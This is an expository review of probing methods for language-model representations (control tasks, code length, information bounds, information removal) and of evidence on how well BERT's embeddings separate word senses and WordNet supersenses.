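Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how well a probe can memorise words. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. For example, "trout" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. No rule of grammar predicts these tags, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

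They tested several probes on ELMo's first contextual layer:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 directions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer improved accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points but made the probe far better at memorising. With this layer, the non-linear probe also often mislabelled "Systems" and "Operations" in company names as plural proper nouns, apparently because it combined the final "s" with evidence that the word was part of a name. The linear probe made this mistake less often.

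These results support using linear probes, but 71.2% on random tags is still high. The tag set had 45 labels and ELMo's vectors have 1,024 numbers, so this probe was the same size as a supersense probe for BERT-large. Very common words such as "the" probably made the control task easier, since a probe can label a large share of any text by memorising a few hundred words. Supersense probes benefit less from this because WordNet covers only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

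Comparing layers by selectivity instead of score can change which one looks better. The linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first contextual layer and 96.6% on the second, but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4, compared with 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have scored slightly higher because it makes words easier to recognise. BERT could have a similar problem if its top layers recover the word's identity, as the top layers did in Voita and colleagues' smaller model.

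Pimentel and colleagues object that memorisation is part of knowing a language. A probe that has learned that "sword" means an artifact has learned a true fact about English. They also point out that control tasks remove ambiguity, since each word has the same tag everywhere. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a different problem. Its method prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier on the model's vectors, and it scored 74.5% on random tags. It was the least selective method in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper concludes that researchers cannot attribute success on random tags to the probe alone, because the model's representations also help to identify each word.

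Selectivity is still a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents it as a baseline for interpreting high accuracy. More recent work adapts the control to the specific shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed when researchers transplant them. States from earlier in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better than this control.

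A similar control would suit word senses well. Researchers could shuffle the sense labels among the occurrences of each word, such as "bass". Each word would keep its usual mixture of senses, but the labels would no longer match the sentences. Any advantage over this control would have to come from information about context, whereas an advantage over Hewitt and Liang's random tags can also come from learning which category a word usually belongs to.

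### Measuring the effort behind a score

Voita and Titov propose measuring how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice has the labels, and she has to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. Without using the vectors, sending one of 45 equally likely supersenses takes log₂ 45 = 5.49 bits, so sending all the labels in SemCor would take about 1.24 million bits. With a probe, a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. The 33% for "trout" as food corresponds to 1.6 bits, and 90% would correspond to 0.15.

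Bob also needs the probe. In the version that Voita and Titov call online coding, Alice sends a small block of labels without using a probe. Both of them train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the next, larger block. They repeat this until Bob has all the labels. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(next block),

where t₁ is the size of the first block, K is the number of categories and p_i is the probability from the probe trained on all blocks so far. If the vectors have a clear structure, the probe predicts well after a few examples and the total is short. If it has to memorise each word, the early blocks help less and the total is long. A second version, variational coding, adds an explicit cost for sending the probe's weights. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes these as the two standard ways to compute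 code lengths for neural networks.

Code length can show that a layer represents parts of speech better than random tags even when accuracy suggests the opposite. On ELMo's context-free input layer, the code length with a non-linear probe was 163 kilobits for real tags and 267 for random ones, but the probe's accuracy was 93.7% on real tags and 96.3% on random ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on this layer ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight, while code length ranked them correctly in all ten.

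The method could also help with supersenses. Probes of two models might both reach 67%, but one probe might need a tenth as much training data, which would suggest that its model's vectors organise the categories more clearly. Belinkov cites evidence that properties with shorter codes are also more likely to influence a model's predictions. However, a long code can have other causes. If annotators label similar uses inconsistently, the exceptions will take extra bits to describe, even if the vectors are perfectly organised.

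### Can a probe show that BERT added information?

Pimentel and colleagues make a more basic objection. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence alone, and no calculation can create information about a label that was missing from its input. If T is the label, S the sentence and R the vectors, then

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).

Pimentel and colleagues assume that different sentences always produce different vectors. If they are right, someone with unlimited computing power could recover the sentence from its vectors. BERT's vectors would then contain exactly as much information about the meaning of "bass" as the sentence does, and a probe could never show that BERT had added information.

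On this view, researchers who want to measure information should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complicated. A probe's loss gives a lower bound on the information in the vectors:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before reading the vector, and H_q(T | R) is the probe's average loss. A better probe has a lower loss, which brings the bound closer to the true value.

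Pimentel and colleagues suggest comparing BERT with a control function that discards some of BERT's information, such as one that replaces each contextual embedding with a static embedding of the same word. With perfect probes, the difference would be how much the sentence reveals about a label beyond what the word itself reveals. That amount is a property of English, so it would be the same for any model whose vectors preserve the sentence. Belinkov cites *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) for the finding that control functions and control tasks are almost equivalent as criteria.

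Real probes can miss information that a vector contains. In six of the eleven languages that Pimentel and colleagues tested, their part-of-speech probe did slightly worse with BERT than with static embeddings, although BERT's vectors should in theory contain at least as much information. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning from limited data, and recommend that future work focus on how easily a probe can extract a property. A linear supersense probe is also best understood as a measure of how easily supersenses can be extracted. BERT may add no information about "bass", but it can rearrange the information in the sentence so that a single matrix can separate food from instruments.

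### Testing use by removing information

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is available. To test whether BERT uses information about a property, Elazar and colleagues removed it from BERT's vectors and measured how well BERT could still predict words. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, projected the vectors to remove the directions the classifier used, and trained another classifier on the result. They repeated this until no linear classifier could do better than always giving the most common label. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions from the original vectors.

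The results for visible words show little connection between a probe's accuracy and the importance of what it reads:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before removal | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
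| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could detect the start of a phrase fairly well, but removing this information from BERT's final vectors did not harm word prediction. BERT may have used the information in earlier layers, since removing it from middle layers at masked positions made predictions slightly worse. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal harmed prediction, though six properties are too few to establish a general rule.

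The removal experiments did not test word senses, and supersenses would be difficult to remove cleanly. The detailed part-of-speech task had 45 categories, the same number as WordNet's supersenses, and removing that information took 585 of the vector's 768 directions. Removing 585 directions at random was enough to reduce word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 56.5%. Supersenses also include the part of speech, since noun.food and verb.motion differ in grammar as well as meaning. A fall in accuracy after removing supersenses might therefore show only that BERT uses parts of speech. Removing only the distinctions among noun categories would be a fairer test. Even then, the method removes only what linear classifiers can find, and later layers may recover some of what was removed.

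Some researchers avoid trained probes because they are concerned that a model may not use the information a probe finds. In *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026), Başar, Matusevych and colleagues study "may" and "must", which can express permission or obligation, or a belief about what is likely. They average a model's vectors for each sense and assign a new occurrence to the closer average. With RoBERTa, this method correctly classified 100% of uses of "may" and 94% of uses of "must" in carefully constructed sentences. With a small model trained only on speech to children, its accuracy was close to chance.

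Comparing vectors with averages avoids training a matrix, but the boundary between two averages is still flat, so the method is a linear classifier. Like a trained probe, it shows only what information is available in the vectors. Başar and colleagues also measure surprisal, the negative log probability that a model gives to a word. They place the same sentence after two different contexts and compare the surprisal of "must" in each case. This measures the model's own predictions, but it requires matched pairs of texts, which only one of their four datasets provided.

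### A case where the data decided the result

Vijayakumar, van Genabith and Ostermann (2024) show in *Probing Context Localization of Polysemous Words in Pre-trained Language Model Sub-Layers* how strongly the data can affect a sense probe. They trained linear classifiers on three kinds of vector from each of BERT-base's 12 layers and repeated the experiment on three datasets, each time using 80% of the examples for training and 20% for testing.

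The first dataset had short sentences in which the ambiguous word was always the second word, such as "The newspaper fired its editor in chief". The probes worked on these sentences and did best in BERT's middle and upper layers. The second dataset had longer sentences from news and Wikipedia, with many more examples of some senses than of others. Accuracy on this dataset barely varied from layer to layer. The third dataset was a subset of the long sentences with only one example of each sense, and the probes performed very poorly on it.

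The probe's failure on the third dataset is probably weak evidence about BERT. If each sense appears in only one sentence, that sentence is in either the training set or the test set. The probe would then be tested only on senses missing from its training data, and it could not have learned their labels however clearly BERT separated them.

Vijayakumar and colleagues attribute the flat results on the full dataset to its size and imbalance between senses. A probe that recognises each word and gives its most common sense would score about the same at every layer. Shuffling the labels within each word would test this explanation. They also suggest that BERT may have done poorly because it was trained on books and their data came from news. This seems less likely, since Wikipedia supplied most of BERT's training text and part of their dataset.

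They conclude that the success on short sentences does not generalise to other word positions and longer contexts. That caution is reasonable, but the datasets also differed in their words, number of senses and balance of labels. To isolate the effect of context length, researchers would need to lengthen the same sentences and keep everything else constant.

### Interpreting a low score

Low probe accuracy does not prove that a model has not represented a property. If the probe is poor, the lower bound from Pimentel and colleagues can be far below the true amount of information. Belinkov quotes earlier researchers who took low accuracy to mean that the model had not represented the property, or at least not in a useful way.

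A linear probe can miss information that is present and easy to compute. Suppose vectors at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are foods, while those at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are artifacts. No straight line can classify more than three of the four correctly. But multiplying the two coordinates separates the groups, because the product is positive for foods and negative for artifacts. Hewitt and Liang found a possible real example when they trained probes to identify which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. A probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3%, compared with 89.0% for a simpler one. But the more complex probe was also very good at memorising random answers, so some of its lead may have come from the probe itself rather than the vectors.

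Further measurements can narrow down the cause of a low score. If a linear probe also fails on its own training examples, flat boundaries probably do not fit the labels. If it fits those examples but fails on new ones, it may need more data or may have memorised individual words. A candidate filter, which rules out categories that a word can never have, shows how many errors involve those categories. Agreement between human annotators gives a rough upper limit on any score.

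A low score means that anyone who trains a linear layer on the same frozen vectors with similar data should expect similarly low accuracy. Researchers can also use scores to compare two models if they use the same probe, layer, training set and scoring rule for both. Levine and colleagues compared BERT and SenseBERT this way. But Belinkov warns that a ranking by accuracy can reverse under another measure, such as selectivity, so even a clear difference in accuracy may partly reflect how easily a probe can recognise words in each model's vectors.

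## Evidence that BERT's embeddings separate word senses

The most favourable evidence about word senses in BERT comes from comparing occurrences of one word with each other.

### Maps of single words

*Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* mapped the word "die" using 1,000 sentences from the introductions of Wikipedia articles. BERT-base produced a 768-number embedding of "die" for each sentence, and UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep neighbouring points together, reduced each embedding to two numbers. The points formed three clusters, and those within one cluster were also arranged by the number of people who died. Later papers cite the study under either Andy Coenen's or Emily Reif's name because the preprint and conference version list the authors in different orders.

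The companion essay *Language, Context, and Geometry in Neural Networks*, by Coenen, Reif and colleagues, describes maps of other words. The map for "walk" separates its uses as a noun from its uses as a verb. The map for "class" has separate regions for social classes, school classes, class-action lawsuits and equivalence classes in mathematics.

The maps also change from layer to layer. After one layer, the points for "happy", which has a single sense, form a spiral ordered by the word's position in the sentence, while those for "class" already group by meaning. Clusters are often more distinct in the middle layers and partly merge in the top layers. The merging would fit with the top layers recovering the word's identity, as they did in Voita and colleagues' smaller model, but Coenen and colleagues consider the reason an open question.

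Maps like these are only suggestive. UMAP can exaggerate the gaps between groups, and the researchers picked the words and annotated the clusters by hand.

### A classifier built from averages

Coenen and colleagues tested this more systematically with a nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each occurrence of a word to whichever of that word's senses has the closest average vector. Trained on SemCor and evaluated on the standard test collection, the classifier scored 71.1 F1 with embeddings from BERT-base's final layer. The same method scored 70.1 with ELMo, and the most-frequent-sense baseline scored 64.8. BERT's 6.3-point gain over the baseline removes about 18% of the baseline's errors.

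The researchers then looked for a linear projection that would bring uses of the same sense closer together. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Training adjusted a matrix to raise the average similarity within senses and lower it between senses. They limited how far these averages could move, because otherwise the matrix simply pushed well-separated clusters even further apart. As a control, they also tested random matrices of the same size:

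| Dimensions kept | Trained projection | Random projection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 71.5 | 70.5 |
| 128 | 71.2 | 69.6 |
| 64 | 70.2 | 68.0 |
| 32 | 68.0 | 64.6 |
| 16 | 65.3 | 61.0 |

A trained projection to 128 dimensions did as well as the full vector, and a random one lost only about 1.5 points. Coenen and colleagues suggest that information about senses may occupy a small part of BERT's space, separate from the part that represents grammar. The results at 128 dimensions are weak evidence for this, because random projections roughly preserve the distances between vectors, so moderate compression lowers the score only slightly whether or not senses have their own subspace. The trained projection has a clearer advantage at 16 dimensions, where the random one falls below the most-frequent-sense baseline.

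The classifier's accuracy rose steadily from the first layer to the last. This counts against the expectation that senses would be easiest to read somewhat below the top layer, at least for this method. However, the trained projection improved results from earlier layers much more than from the final one, so those layers contained more sense information than was apparent from the untransformed distances. *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation* (Loureiro, Pilehvar and colleagues, 2021) also found upper layers better than lower ones, although the best layers differed. The sum of the last four layers scored 72.2 with BERT-base and 73.5 with BERT-large on the standard collection.

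### Joining two senses in one sentence

If context determines where a vector lies, adding a misleading context should move it. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* tests this with 25,096 pairs of SemCor sentences that use the same word in different senses. In one pair, a man "went to London" in the first sentence and another "went prone on his stomach" in the second. For each occurrence, the researchers computed

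ratio = similarity to the average for the correct sense / similarity to the average for the other sense.

A ratio below 1 counts as an error. They then joined the two sentences with "and" and measured again.

In the final layer, the average ratio fell from 1.43 to 1.28, and the error rate rose from 2.43% to 8.23%. Joining a random sentence instead did not change the ratio, so the extra length did not cause the drop. The researchers conclude that words can take on meaning from all their neighbours, even those in an unrelated statement. Still, more than 90% of the vectors stayed closer to the correct sense.

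The test with the 2.43% error rate was much easier than the standard collection, where the error rate was roughly 29%. It had only two possible answers, and the sense averages seem to have included the occurrence being tested. If so, the average for a sense that occurred only once was identical to the vector being classified. The increase in errors is more informative than either rate alone.

### Nearest neighbours and their mistakes

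Wiedemann, Remus and colleagues (2019), in *Does BERT Make Any Sense?*, compared new occurrences with individual training examples. Their classifier finds the labelled occurrence of the same word with the most similar vector and copies its sense. This makes errors easier to interpret, because each prediction comes with the sentence that caused it. They tested BERT-large against ELMo and Flair, another model that uses recurrent networks:

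| Test set | Most-frequent-sense baseline | Flair | ELMo | BERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Senseval-2, selected words | 54.8 | 65.3 | 67.6 | 76.1 |
| Senseval-3, selected words | 59.0 | 68.8 | 70.7 | 78.6 |
| SemEval-2007, fine senses | 48.4 | 45.9 | 52.6 | 59.8 |
| SemEval-2007, coarse senses | 70.9 | 69.2 | 70.8 | 73.6 |

BERT beat the baseline by about 20 points on the two Senseval tests, which come with their own training sentences for a limited set of words. Their training sets have about 11 and 33 examples per sense, compared with about seven in SemCor, the training data for the SemEval results shown here. With fewer examples, the nearest training sentence is more likely to resemble the new one in some way unrelated to the word's sense.

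Another, simpler reason for the small gain on coarse senses is that the classifier could match a noun with a verb of the same spelling. When Wiedemann and colleagues allowed only matches with the same part of speech, the coarse score rose from 73.6 to 79.3.

Many of the remaining errors are understandable. The classifier matched a sentence in which a soldier takes cover behind a "grass bank" with one in which guns stand along a "river bank", probably helped by the military setting. WordNet lists a long ridge of earth and the sloping land beside water as different senses. The classifier also matched two sentences about companies' "land banks". One was labeled as a financial institution and the other as a supply or stock, although both seem to mean land held for development.

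Nearest-neighbour classification is also a fairly weak way to extract word senses from the vectors. Wiedemann and colleagues cite an earlier system that fed BERT's vectors into a trained neural network and scored 90.6 on the coarse test and 71.4 on the fine one. Their own best scores were 85.3 and 63.2. The earlier system also merged some of WordNet's labels, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference.

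### Flat boundaries without clear gaps

A flat boundary can separate the vectors of two senses even if they do not form clusters, because there may be no gap between them. *How does BERT capture semantics?* (Yenicelik, Schmidt and Kilcher, 2020) tested for both separability and clustering on SemCor.

Linear classifiers were trained to distinguish the two most common senses of "was", "one" and "is" from BERT's embeddings. Their average accuracy on held-out examples was 80% when the embeddings were compressed to 20 dimensions and 89% with 100. The two senses were balanced, so guessing would score about 50%. Compression was needed because at most 500 occurrences of each word were used, and in the original 768 dimensions a flat boundary can split almost any 500 points in any way.

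In *Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge*, Nair, Srinivasan and Meylan (2020) trained a separate linear probe for each of 401 words in SemCor, leaving out senses with fewer than ten examples. The probes averaged 0.76 F1, compared with 0.44 for always choosing the most common sense. The gap in plain accuracy is probably smaller, because their version of F1 penalises a baseline that never predicts the other senses.

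Clustering gave much weaker results. Yenicelik and colleagues ran five clustering algorithms without sense labels, then compared the clusters with WordNet's senses using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones. The best algorithm reached 0.457 after extensive tuning, short of the 0.7 the researchers wanted for a convincing match. With default settings, the algorithms found no distinct clusters.

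The clusters reflected more than word sense. For "arms", the best algorithm grouped the uses that meant weapons, but it also separated handcuffed arms from arms in an embrace. Yenicelik and colleagues attribute such splits to sentiment, and conclude that BERT's regions of meaning blend into one another and overlap with differences in grammar and sentiment.

Later work has not removed this difficulty. In *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (2026), when senses occurred at their natural frequencies, the best systems for discovering them did no better than putting all occurrences of a word into one cluster. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) describes the same result for a large language model asked to do the clustering. Many words have one dominant sense in ordinary text, so dividing their occurrences often splits a single sense.

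A word's sense affects how similar its BERT vectors are, even where clusters are hard to find. In *Let's Play Mono-Poly*, Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2021) measured the average cosine similarity among ten occurrences of each of 418 words with several senses and 418 with one. For the words with several senses, the vectors were most similar when all ten occurrences had the same sense, less similar with a natural mixture of senses, and least similar with an even mixture.

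Words with only one sense, such as "hotel", had the most consistent vectors. The vectors of words with several senses, such as "room", varied more on average, even when all ten sentences used the same sense. Garí Soler and Apidianaki conclude that BERT learned during pre-training which words are ambiguous. Another possible explanation is that individual senses of ambiguous words tend to occur in more varied contexts.

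### Related and unrelated meanings

People see some senses of a word as much closer in meaning than others, but dictionary labels don't record these differences in closeness. To measure them, Nair and colleagues asked 105 students to arrange the senses of words on a computer screen, with related senses close together. Each student saw some of the 32 words in the study. The researchers compared the average distances between senses on the screen with the distances between BERT's average vectors for the same senses.

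The correlation between people's and BERT's rankings of the pairs was 0.565, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Random placements gave 0.062. For "table", BERT placed the piece of furniture closer to a table set for a meal than to a table of data. Agreement was weaker for words whose senses were more evenly balanced in SemCor (0.345) than for other words (0.570).

Nair and colleagues' linear probes distinguished unrelated senses of a word (homonymy) much better than related ones (polysemy), with average F1 scores of 0.992 and 0.752. The researchers themselves classified the pairs as related or unrelated, and the sample was small. Still, the result helps explain why supersenses might be difficult, since they separate some closely related senses, such as an animal and its meat.

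*Analyzing Homonymy Disambiguation Capabilities of Pretrained Language Models* (Proietti, Perrella and colleagues, 2024) tested unrelated meanings on a larger scale. The Oxford Dictionary of English gives homonyms separate entries, so three linguists matched WordNet's senses to those entries for 2,394 words. For example, they grouped two senses of the verb "list", making a list and entering something in it, and separated them from leaning to one side, as a ship does.

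The researchers then used frozen embeddings and a nearest-neighbour rule to choose between homonyms in 609 test examples. BERT-large scored 95.2% and the most-frequent-sense baseline scored 84.4%, so BERT-large made less than a third as many errors. The test included only cases where every possible homonym had at least one training example. BERT still made mistakes on unusual uses such as "Erosion listed the old tree", where it chose the meaning related to lists.

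RoBERTa, which also learned by masked-word prediction, scored 93.9%. ELECTRA and DeBERTa-v3 learned to detect replaced words instead, and their best scores were 90.0% and 91.5%. Masked-word prediction may therefore suit this task better, but the four models differ in other ways.

Proietti and colleagues also trained a small non-linear network on BERT's frozen embeddings to choose among WordNet's fine-grained senses. On the same 609 examples, it chose the right fine-grained sense 74.1% of the time and a sense of the right homonym 96.4% of the time, so most of its wrong choices were related senses.

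### Twenty nouns with plenty of examples

Loureiro and colleagues built CoarseWSD-20, a dataset of 20 ambiguous nouns, to test BERT under nearly ideal conditions. They used links in Wikipedia as labels, so a sentence in which "crane" links to the article on the bird is an example of that sense. Two experts chose the nouns and senses so that people could easily tell the senses apart. Each noun has two to five senses, and the average noun has 1,160 training sentences and 510 test sentences.

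The researchers compared frozen embeddings, classified by the nearest average, with versions of BERT fine-tuned separately for each noun. They also trained a linear classifier on static embeddings of all the words in the sentence:

| Method | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Most-frequent-sense baseline | 66.5% |
| Static embeddings | 93.8% |
| BERT-base, frozen | 94.0% |
| BERT-large, frozen | 95.8% |
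| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 97.4% |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 97.5% |

Frozen BERT did very well, but BERT-base barely beat the static embeddings. A few nearby words are apparently enough to identify most of these senses, which fits the evidence that masked-word models learn a great deal from co-occurrence. However, the static classifier relied more on how common each sense was. When Loureiro and colleagues trained with equal numbers of each sense, the static classifier's accuracy fell by 5.8 points, while frozen BERT-base's fell by 0.7.

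"Bass" was one of the harder words. The dataset includes its bass guitar, double bass and singing voice senses, but not the fish. Frozen BERT-large scored 84.5%, fine-tuned BERT-large 95.8% and the static classifier 94.2%. A person labelling 50 of the sentences agreed with Wikipedia's links 90% of the time. The two trained classifiers could learn that most examples referred to bass guitars, whereas the nearest-average rule used with frozen BERT-large ignores frequency. Fine-tuned BERT-large lost 4.4 points on "bass" when the training data were balanced, so frequency explains part of its lead over the frozen model, but probably not all.

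Frozen embeddings needed far fewer examples than fine-tuning:

| Share of training data used | BERT-large, frozen | BERT-large, fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 95.5% | 89.0% |
| 10% | 95.7% | 95.3% |
| 25% | 95.7% | 96.3% |
| 100% | 95.8% | 97.5% |

In a separate experiment, three example sentences per sense were enough for competitive results. This is good evidence that pre-training had already arranged the vectors by meaning, because three examples can do little more than show the classifier which region matches which sense. With one example per sense, fine-tuning was erratic. In three runs, it mislabelled 1%, 60% and 70% of the financial uses of "bank" as river banks, compared with 2%, 0% and 0% for frozen embeddings.

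The results also held outside Wikipedia. On sentences from SemCor and the standard test sets, frozen BERT-large averaged 93.8% for the seven nouns with enough examples.

### Rare senses

CoarseWSD-20 leaves out senses with very few examples. Gessler and Schneider (2021), in *BERT Has Uncommon Sense*, tested how well BERT groups rarer senses. They took one occurrence of a word, ranked the word's other occurrences by similarity to it, and checked how many of the top 50 had the same sense.

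The nouns and verbs came from OntoNotes, a corpus whose editors merged WordNet's senses until annotators agreed well enough. The score averages the share of correct results over the top 1, top 2 and so on up to the top 50. It rewards correct results near the top of the list. A sense counts as rare here if it makes up less than a quarter of the word's occurrences, and a word as frequent if it occurs more than 500 times:

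| Sense and word | Random ranking | BERT-base | Perfect ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare sense, less frequent word | 11.6 | 41.6 | 82.0 |
| Common sense, less frequent word | 62.4 | 81.9 | 93.9 |
| Rare sense, frequent word | 9.6 | 48.5 | 100 |
| Common sense, frequent word | 76.1 | 88.5 | 100 |

A perfect ranking can score below 100 because some senses have fewer than 50 other examples. On rare senses, BERT did far better than chance but achieved only about 43% of the possible improvement over a random ranking. On common senses, it achieved 62% of that improvement for less frequent words and 52% for frequent ones.

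In individual searches, BERT found some uses of a word in the same sense but missed others. Given "pull off another million before lunch", it ranked the five other uses of "pull" in this sense 3rd, 4th, 5th, 6th and 41st among 78 occurrences. In a second corpus, of prepositions, Gessler and Schneider searched for uses of "on" that mean regularly taking a drug. Only 14 of 1,728 occurrences had this sense. BERT put four of them in the top four places but missed eight altogether, including "high on drugs". It seemed to rank sentences with similar grammar higher, such as those containing "I was on".

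Other models did worse than BERT on the rare senses of less frequent words. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT and does better on general language benchmarks, but it scored 32.9 to BERT's 41.6. Fine-tuning on a small number of supersense labels raised RoBERTa's score to 37.9, still below BERT's original score.

GPT-2, a next-word model, scored only 18.3. Its embedding of a word cannot reflect later words, such as the "off" in "pull off", and its last layer is used to predict the next word. Gessler and Schneider tested only last layers, so an earlier layer of GPT-2 might have done better.

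### Why clear clusters add only a few points

The cluster maps and the modest gain on the standard collection reflect different things. The maps show a few words, such as "die" and "class", that have clearly distinct meanings, with 1,000 sentences for each word. The standard score is an average over thousands of test words, most of which are very different from these.

Clear homonyms are rare in ordinary text. Proietti and colleagues counted 4,917 ambiguous words in a corrected version of the standard collection, and only 353 of them, about 7%, could belong to more than one homonym. Their most-frequent-sense baseline chose the wrong homonym 15.6% of the time. If the same rate applied here, correcting every one of these errors would raise the overall score by only

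0.072 × 15.6 ≈ 1.1 points.

BERT's gain of 6.3 points therefore probably comes mostly from related senses, which its vectors separate less cleanly.

The baseline is also hard to beat when one sense dominates. The results that Loureiro and colleagues report for frozen BERT-base show how a model can separate two senses and still lose to a rule that ignores context:

| Word | Accuracy, most frequent sense | Accuracy, BERT | Average recall per sense, most frequent sense | Average recall per sense, BERT |
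| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| crane | 51.6% | 93.6% | 50% | 93.5% |
| yard | 84.7% | 76.4% | 50% | 86.1% |
| deck | 92.9% | 89.9% | 50% | 88.0% |
| bank | 95.2% | 99.6% | 50% | 95.5% |

Recall is the share of a sense's examples that the classifier finds. Loureiro and colleagues call BERT's per-sense averages macro-F1, but the numbers match average recall. Judging from the scores for "yard", BERT recognised all 11 examples of the pole that holds a ship's sail, but also gave that label to 17 of the 61 examples of the unit of length. The baseline had higher accuracy even though it found none of the ship's yards. BERT gained 42 points on "crane", whose two senses are almost equally common, but could gain at most 4.8 on "bank".

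Frozen BERT-large also beat the baseline across parts of speech. On the standard collection, its lead was 13.6 points on verbs, where the baseline is weakest, and 4.8 points on adverbs, where the baseline is strongest.

Gaps in the training data, SemCor, lower the average further. BERT contributes nothing for words that SemCor lacks, and the classifier cannot recognise senses that don't appear in it.

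Coarser labels make the task easier for the baseline as well as for BERT, so they do not necessarily increase BERT's advantage. When Loureiro and colleagues merged WordNet's senses into broad subject areas, BERT-large's score on the standard collection rose from 73.5 to 82.8. The baseline's score rose more, from 64.8 to 76.2, and BERT's lead fell from 8.7 points to 6.6.

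## How often BERT's frozen embeddings give the wrong supersense

In these experiments, a classifier chose among the senses of one word at a time, whereas a supersense classifier has to assign every noun, verb, adjective and adverb in a text to one of the same 45 categories. Frozen BERT did much worse in the best-known test of supersense classification.

### The SemEval-SS test

For SemEval-SS, the supersense version of the standard tests, Levine and colleagues trained a linear classifier on BERT's output embeddings for the labelled words in SemCor. They first kept BERT's weights frozen, then repeated the test with fine-tuning:

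| Model | Frozen | Fine-tuned | Share of errors removed by fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base | 65.1 | 79.2 | 40% |
| BERT-large | 67.3 | 81.1 | 42% |

With frozen embeddings, the classifier mislabelled about 2,530 test words using BERT-base and about 2,370 using BERT-large.

In a summary for their employer, AI21 Labs, Levine and colleagues say they used the frozen test to explore the sense information in the pre-trained embeddings. They treat the fine-tuned score as a measure of the model's potential to acquire such information. Their paper concludes that BERT "often fails to grasp lexical semantics", a stronger claim than the frozen score supports, because a linear classifier can miss information that is present. The fine-tuned scores can't show whether BERT had that information before fine-tuning, because training on 226,036 labels can both rearrange what BERT already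 represents and teach it something new.

The paper gives two examples of words that BERT mislabelled and SenseBERT labelled correctly. In a sentence about a team that "used a battery of the newly developed 'gene probes'", BERT labelled "battery" as noun.artifact, which would suit an electrical battery, instead of noun.group. In a sentence about ten ringers standing in a circle with "one foot ahead of the other", BERT labelled "foot" as noun.quantity, as if it were a unit of length, instead of noun.body.

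Both mistakes are understandable, since "one foot" is a common way to state a distance. In both cases, BERT's label was a category that the word can have in other sentences, so a candidate filter would not have corrected it. But two hand-picked examples can't show how common such errors are, and Levine and colleagues don't say whether the examples came from the frozen or the fine-tuned model.

### Missing checks

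Levine and colleagues report none of the checks that would make the frozen score easier to interpret. They tested only BERT's output layer, gave no score for a rule that ignores context, and did not run a control task with random or shuffled labels. Their description suggests that the classifier chose among all 45 supersenses. They don't mention limiting it to the supersenses WordNet allows for each word, although SenseBERT's pre-training uses those lists. Their appendix gives learning rates and batch sizes for fine-tuning but not for training the classifier on frozen embeddings, so it is hard to judge whether a better-trained linear classifier would have scored higher.

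They also don't break the score down by part of speech, which matters because some parts of speech are much easier than others. Adjectives and adverbs make up 1,301 of the test words, or 18%. Lacerra, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2020) point out in *CSI* that the supersenses for these words reveal little about meaning. For example, "bright" is adj.all whether it describes a lamp or a student. If the classifier labelled 95% of adjectives and adverbs correctly, its accuracy on nouns and verbs must have been only about 59% with BERT-base and 61% with BERT-large.

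### A lookup table that ignores the sentence

Choosing the sense WordNet lists first for each word should do about as well as frozen BERT on this test. Raganato and colleagues found that this rule scored 65.2 on fine senses, compared with 64.8 for the most-frequent-sense baseline. A correct sense always has the correct supersense, so the rule must give the correct supersense for at least 65.2% of the words in SemEval-SS, which is already level with BERT-base.

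Adverbs raise this minimum slightly. The rule chose the right fine sense for 80.9% of them, but any adverb sense gives the right supersense, adv.all. With the accuracy on fine senses for nouns, verbs and adjectives, the number of correct supersenses is at least

0.676 × 4,300 + 0.503 × 1,652 + 0.743 × 955 + 346 ≈ 4,793,

or 66.1% of the test words. Adjectives should raise the score further, because many adjective senses share adj.all. If the lookup labelled every adjective correctly, it would reach 69.5%, two points above frozen BERT-large.

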